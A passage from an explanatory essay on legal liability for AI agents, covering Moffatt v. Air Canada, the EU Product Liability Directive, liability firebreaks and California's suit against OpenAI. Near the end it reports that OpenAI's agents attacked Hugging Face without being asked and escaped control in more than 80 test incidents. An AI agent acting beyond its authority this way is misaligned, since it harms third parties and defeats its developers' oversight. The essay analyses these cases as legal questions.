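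The best-known ruling on such a defence is Canadian and predates AB 316. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Under the policy on another page of the airline's website, the discount didn't apply after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

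Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also didn't expect Moffatt, the customer, to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

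The office could face a similar claim if its negotiating agent told a genuine supplier that the firm would buy fifty boxes of paper a month, and the supplier stocked up. Nobody at the office approved the promise, but the firm had put the agent in a position to make it. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned one chatbot on the company's own website, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for an agent that another firm supplied three handoffs down the chain.

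### Liability without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further because an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable if a defect causes harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

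The office couldn't use it to recover the $1,900. Only natural persons can claim, and the harms they can claim for, such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, don't include money paid to a fraudster.

Suppose instead that the agents buy a heater that its maker has already recalled, and it burns an employee. The employee can claim against the heater's manufacturer. They might also have a claim against the maker of the sourcing agent, if people are entitled to expect purchasing software to check recall notices. No court has decided that question. If both products were defective and contributed to the burn, the employee could recover the full amount from either company. The office would not be liable under the Directive because it only used the agent, though it might be liable as an employer.

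The Directive also makes the employee's case easier to prove. Once the employee has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the employee has shown to be likely.

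Some of Matthias's argument still holds here. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. A manufacturer of learning software is less able to argue that the defect appeared only after the sale, because that defence isn't available for defects in software still under its control.

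The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A European office with a purely financial loss therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which differs from country to country.

### When the chain crosses several firms

So far the office has had one vendor to sue. If several firms supplied the agents, the office has to find out whose agent made the mistake, and each firm may hold only part of the record. Bucci and Lu want records that stop a firm from credibly denying later that it granted an authority or took an action. Signatures alone aren't enough, because a court also needs to know how each firm created the records and protected them from alteration.

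Even records that everyone accepts may conflict. A digital permission may allow the ordering agent to spend $2,000 but leave out the manager's condition about reputable suppliers. The ordering agent's vendor could then use the permission to prove that the payment was authorised, while the manager's instruction proves that it was not. Bucci and Lu also point out that someone may revoke a permission at the moment an agent uses it. They want firms to agree in advance whether an action already under way may finish.

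Sometimes the failure comes from the interaction between agents, so each firm can show that its own agent worked properly. The sourcing agent may have passed on a supplier marked "unverified", while the negotiating agent treated every supplier it received as approved. Both agents did what their makers had described, so the office might struggle to show that either was defective.

Even if the office can identify the mistake, it may not be able to make the right firm pay. Tomašev and colleagues would have each firm claim from the next one down the chain, and insist that no firm can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. But software contracts often cap what a supplier owes. Suppose the office's contract caps its vendor's liability at $600, the vendor's contract caps a supplier-checking service's liability at $100, and the checking service made the mistake. The office recovers $600 of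 its $1,900 loss and bears the other $1,300. The vendor recovers $100 of the $600 from the checking service and bears the remaining $500.

Each party in the chain must also prove its own claim against the next. If three contracts separated the office from the firm at fault, and each claim had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the loss would reach that firm only about half the time. The firm best able to prevent the next mistake would therefore often pay nothing. Few people would pursue three successive claims over $1,900 in any case.

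### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues think it is unrealistic, and perhaps unreasonable, to expect a user to audit agents many handoffs away, so they propose liability firebreaks, set by contract. At a firebreak, an agent would either accept liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the principal for new authority.

In the office chain, a sensible place for a firebreak would be just before the ordering agent pays, since a payment is hard to reverse and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. If the ordering agent's vendor accepts liability, the payment goes ahead and the vendor owes the office $1,900 if the supplier is a sham. Otherwise the agent stops and sends the manager the supplier's name, the price and what it has checked.

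The better choice depends on what the vendor charges for its promise and how well the manager reviews orders. Suppose one order in 500 goes to a fraudster, and each fraud costs $1,900. The expected loss is $3.80 an order, so the vendor would have to charge at least that. If a manager on $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking each order, the review costs $6.67, and paying the vendor is cheaper. If one order in 200 is fraudulent, the expected loss rises to $9.50, and a manager who catches every fraud is cheaper. But if the manager catches only half, the office pays $6.67 for the review and still loses an average of $4.75 an order, so paying the vendor is better.

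The first choice works only if the company that makes the promise can pay. An agent has no money of its own, and a small vendor that insured thousands of offices could go bankrupt after a single widespread fraud. The vendor would need capital or insurance, and the office would have to check that it had one or the other. An office with full cover also has less reason to be careful about what it asks the agent to do.

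The second choice brings back the human bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that halting a chain too often causes approval fatigue. They also warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability. A firebreak avoids this only if the manager has enough information to make a real decision and can refuse without penalty.

A contract also binds only the firms that signed it. If the agents harm an outsider, such as an employee burnt by the heater, that person can sue anyone the law makes liable, wherever the contracts put the firebreak. The firms can then argue over who reimburses whom. Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks but don't test them, so nobody knows how often vendors would accept the liability at a price customers would pay.

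### Voluntary frameworks and outside auditors

In its framework, Singapore's IMDA asks firms to make many of these decisions before they deploy agents. A firm should divide responsibilities among its managers, technical staff and users, and use contracts to set out what its outside suppliers must do. It should also decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. For the office, this would mean deciding beforehand who maintains the list of approved suppliers and who bears the loss if a sham supplier gets through.

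The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation, though organisations remain accountable for their agents under existing law. A court deciding whether the office took reasonable care could still use the framework as a benchmark. That would help answer Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection that nobody agrees what reasonable care for AI means.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to meet a US government deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure.

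These deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September 2026. The commitments apply to companies that develop AI or supply its hardware, so they don't require the office to audit its purchasing chain. They are also weaker than the Market Access Rule, which a regulator can enforce with fines. An auditor could make OpenAI explain its controls, but the company would face no consequences unless someone acted on the report.

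### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack, so the case could test whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do without being asked. The state's two main claims are that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that how it develops AI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

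The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state therefore doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted each agent's move. Matthias's critics answer the responsibility gap in the same way, and this reasoning also prepares the state for the foreseeability argument that AB 316 leaves open.

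OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument is a weak defence because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. The reports and safeguards are more relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes.

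The court had not ruled by early December, and the state's claims remain allegations. The court might also decide the case without settling what duty a developer has to contain its agents. If the judge found only that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, the company would be liable for what its own staff wrote. A ruling on public nuisance would do more to clarify that duty.

California is seeking orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would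 total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements, could produce a much larger sum. Even so, the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect its conduct more.

### Payment without explanation or correction

The dispute in California is also partly about explanation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. A trial could make more of this information public. A settlement might end the case with a payment and leave the causes of most incidents unknown.

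The tribunal in *Moffatt* decided the case without needing to know why the chatbot was wrong. It noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. The order was for money, so it didn't require the airline to correct the chatbot or look for other customers who had received the same answer.

The Product Liability Directive can have a similar effect. If a manufacturer withholds evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which protects the injured person. But the manufacturer can also keep its evidence private by accepting the presumption and paying damages. This may cost it less than disclosure if the evidence would help many other people to sue.

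Having to pay gives a company a reason to fix its product, but sometimes not a strong enough one. Suppose a flaw in the sourcing agent sends 100 customers a year to sham suppliers, each customer loses $1,900, and a repair would cost the vendor $500,000. If every customer claimed the full amount, the flaw would cost the vendor $190,000 a year, and the repair would pay for itself in under three years. If only a quarter claimed, the flaw would cost $47,500 a year, and the repair would take more than ten years to pay for itself.

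People who want an explanation or a correction often need a different legal route. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. That right wouldn't help the office, because the payment wasn't a decision about a person. A court can order a correction through an injunction, which requires someone to do something or stop doing it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The fund and three other nonprofits filed it four days before California sued.

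Few people would go to court for an injunction over an order of paper. The vendor might simply refund the $1,900 without admitting or investigating a fault. The office would have its money back, but the manager still wouldn't know why the agent chose the sham supplier, and the agent could choose another one the following week.
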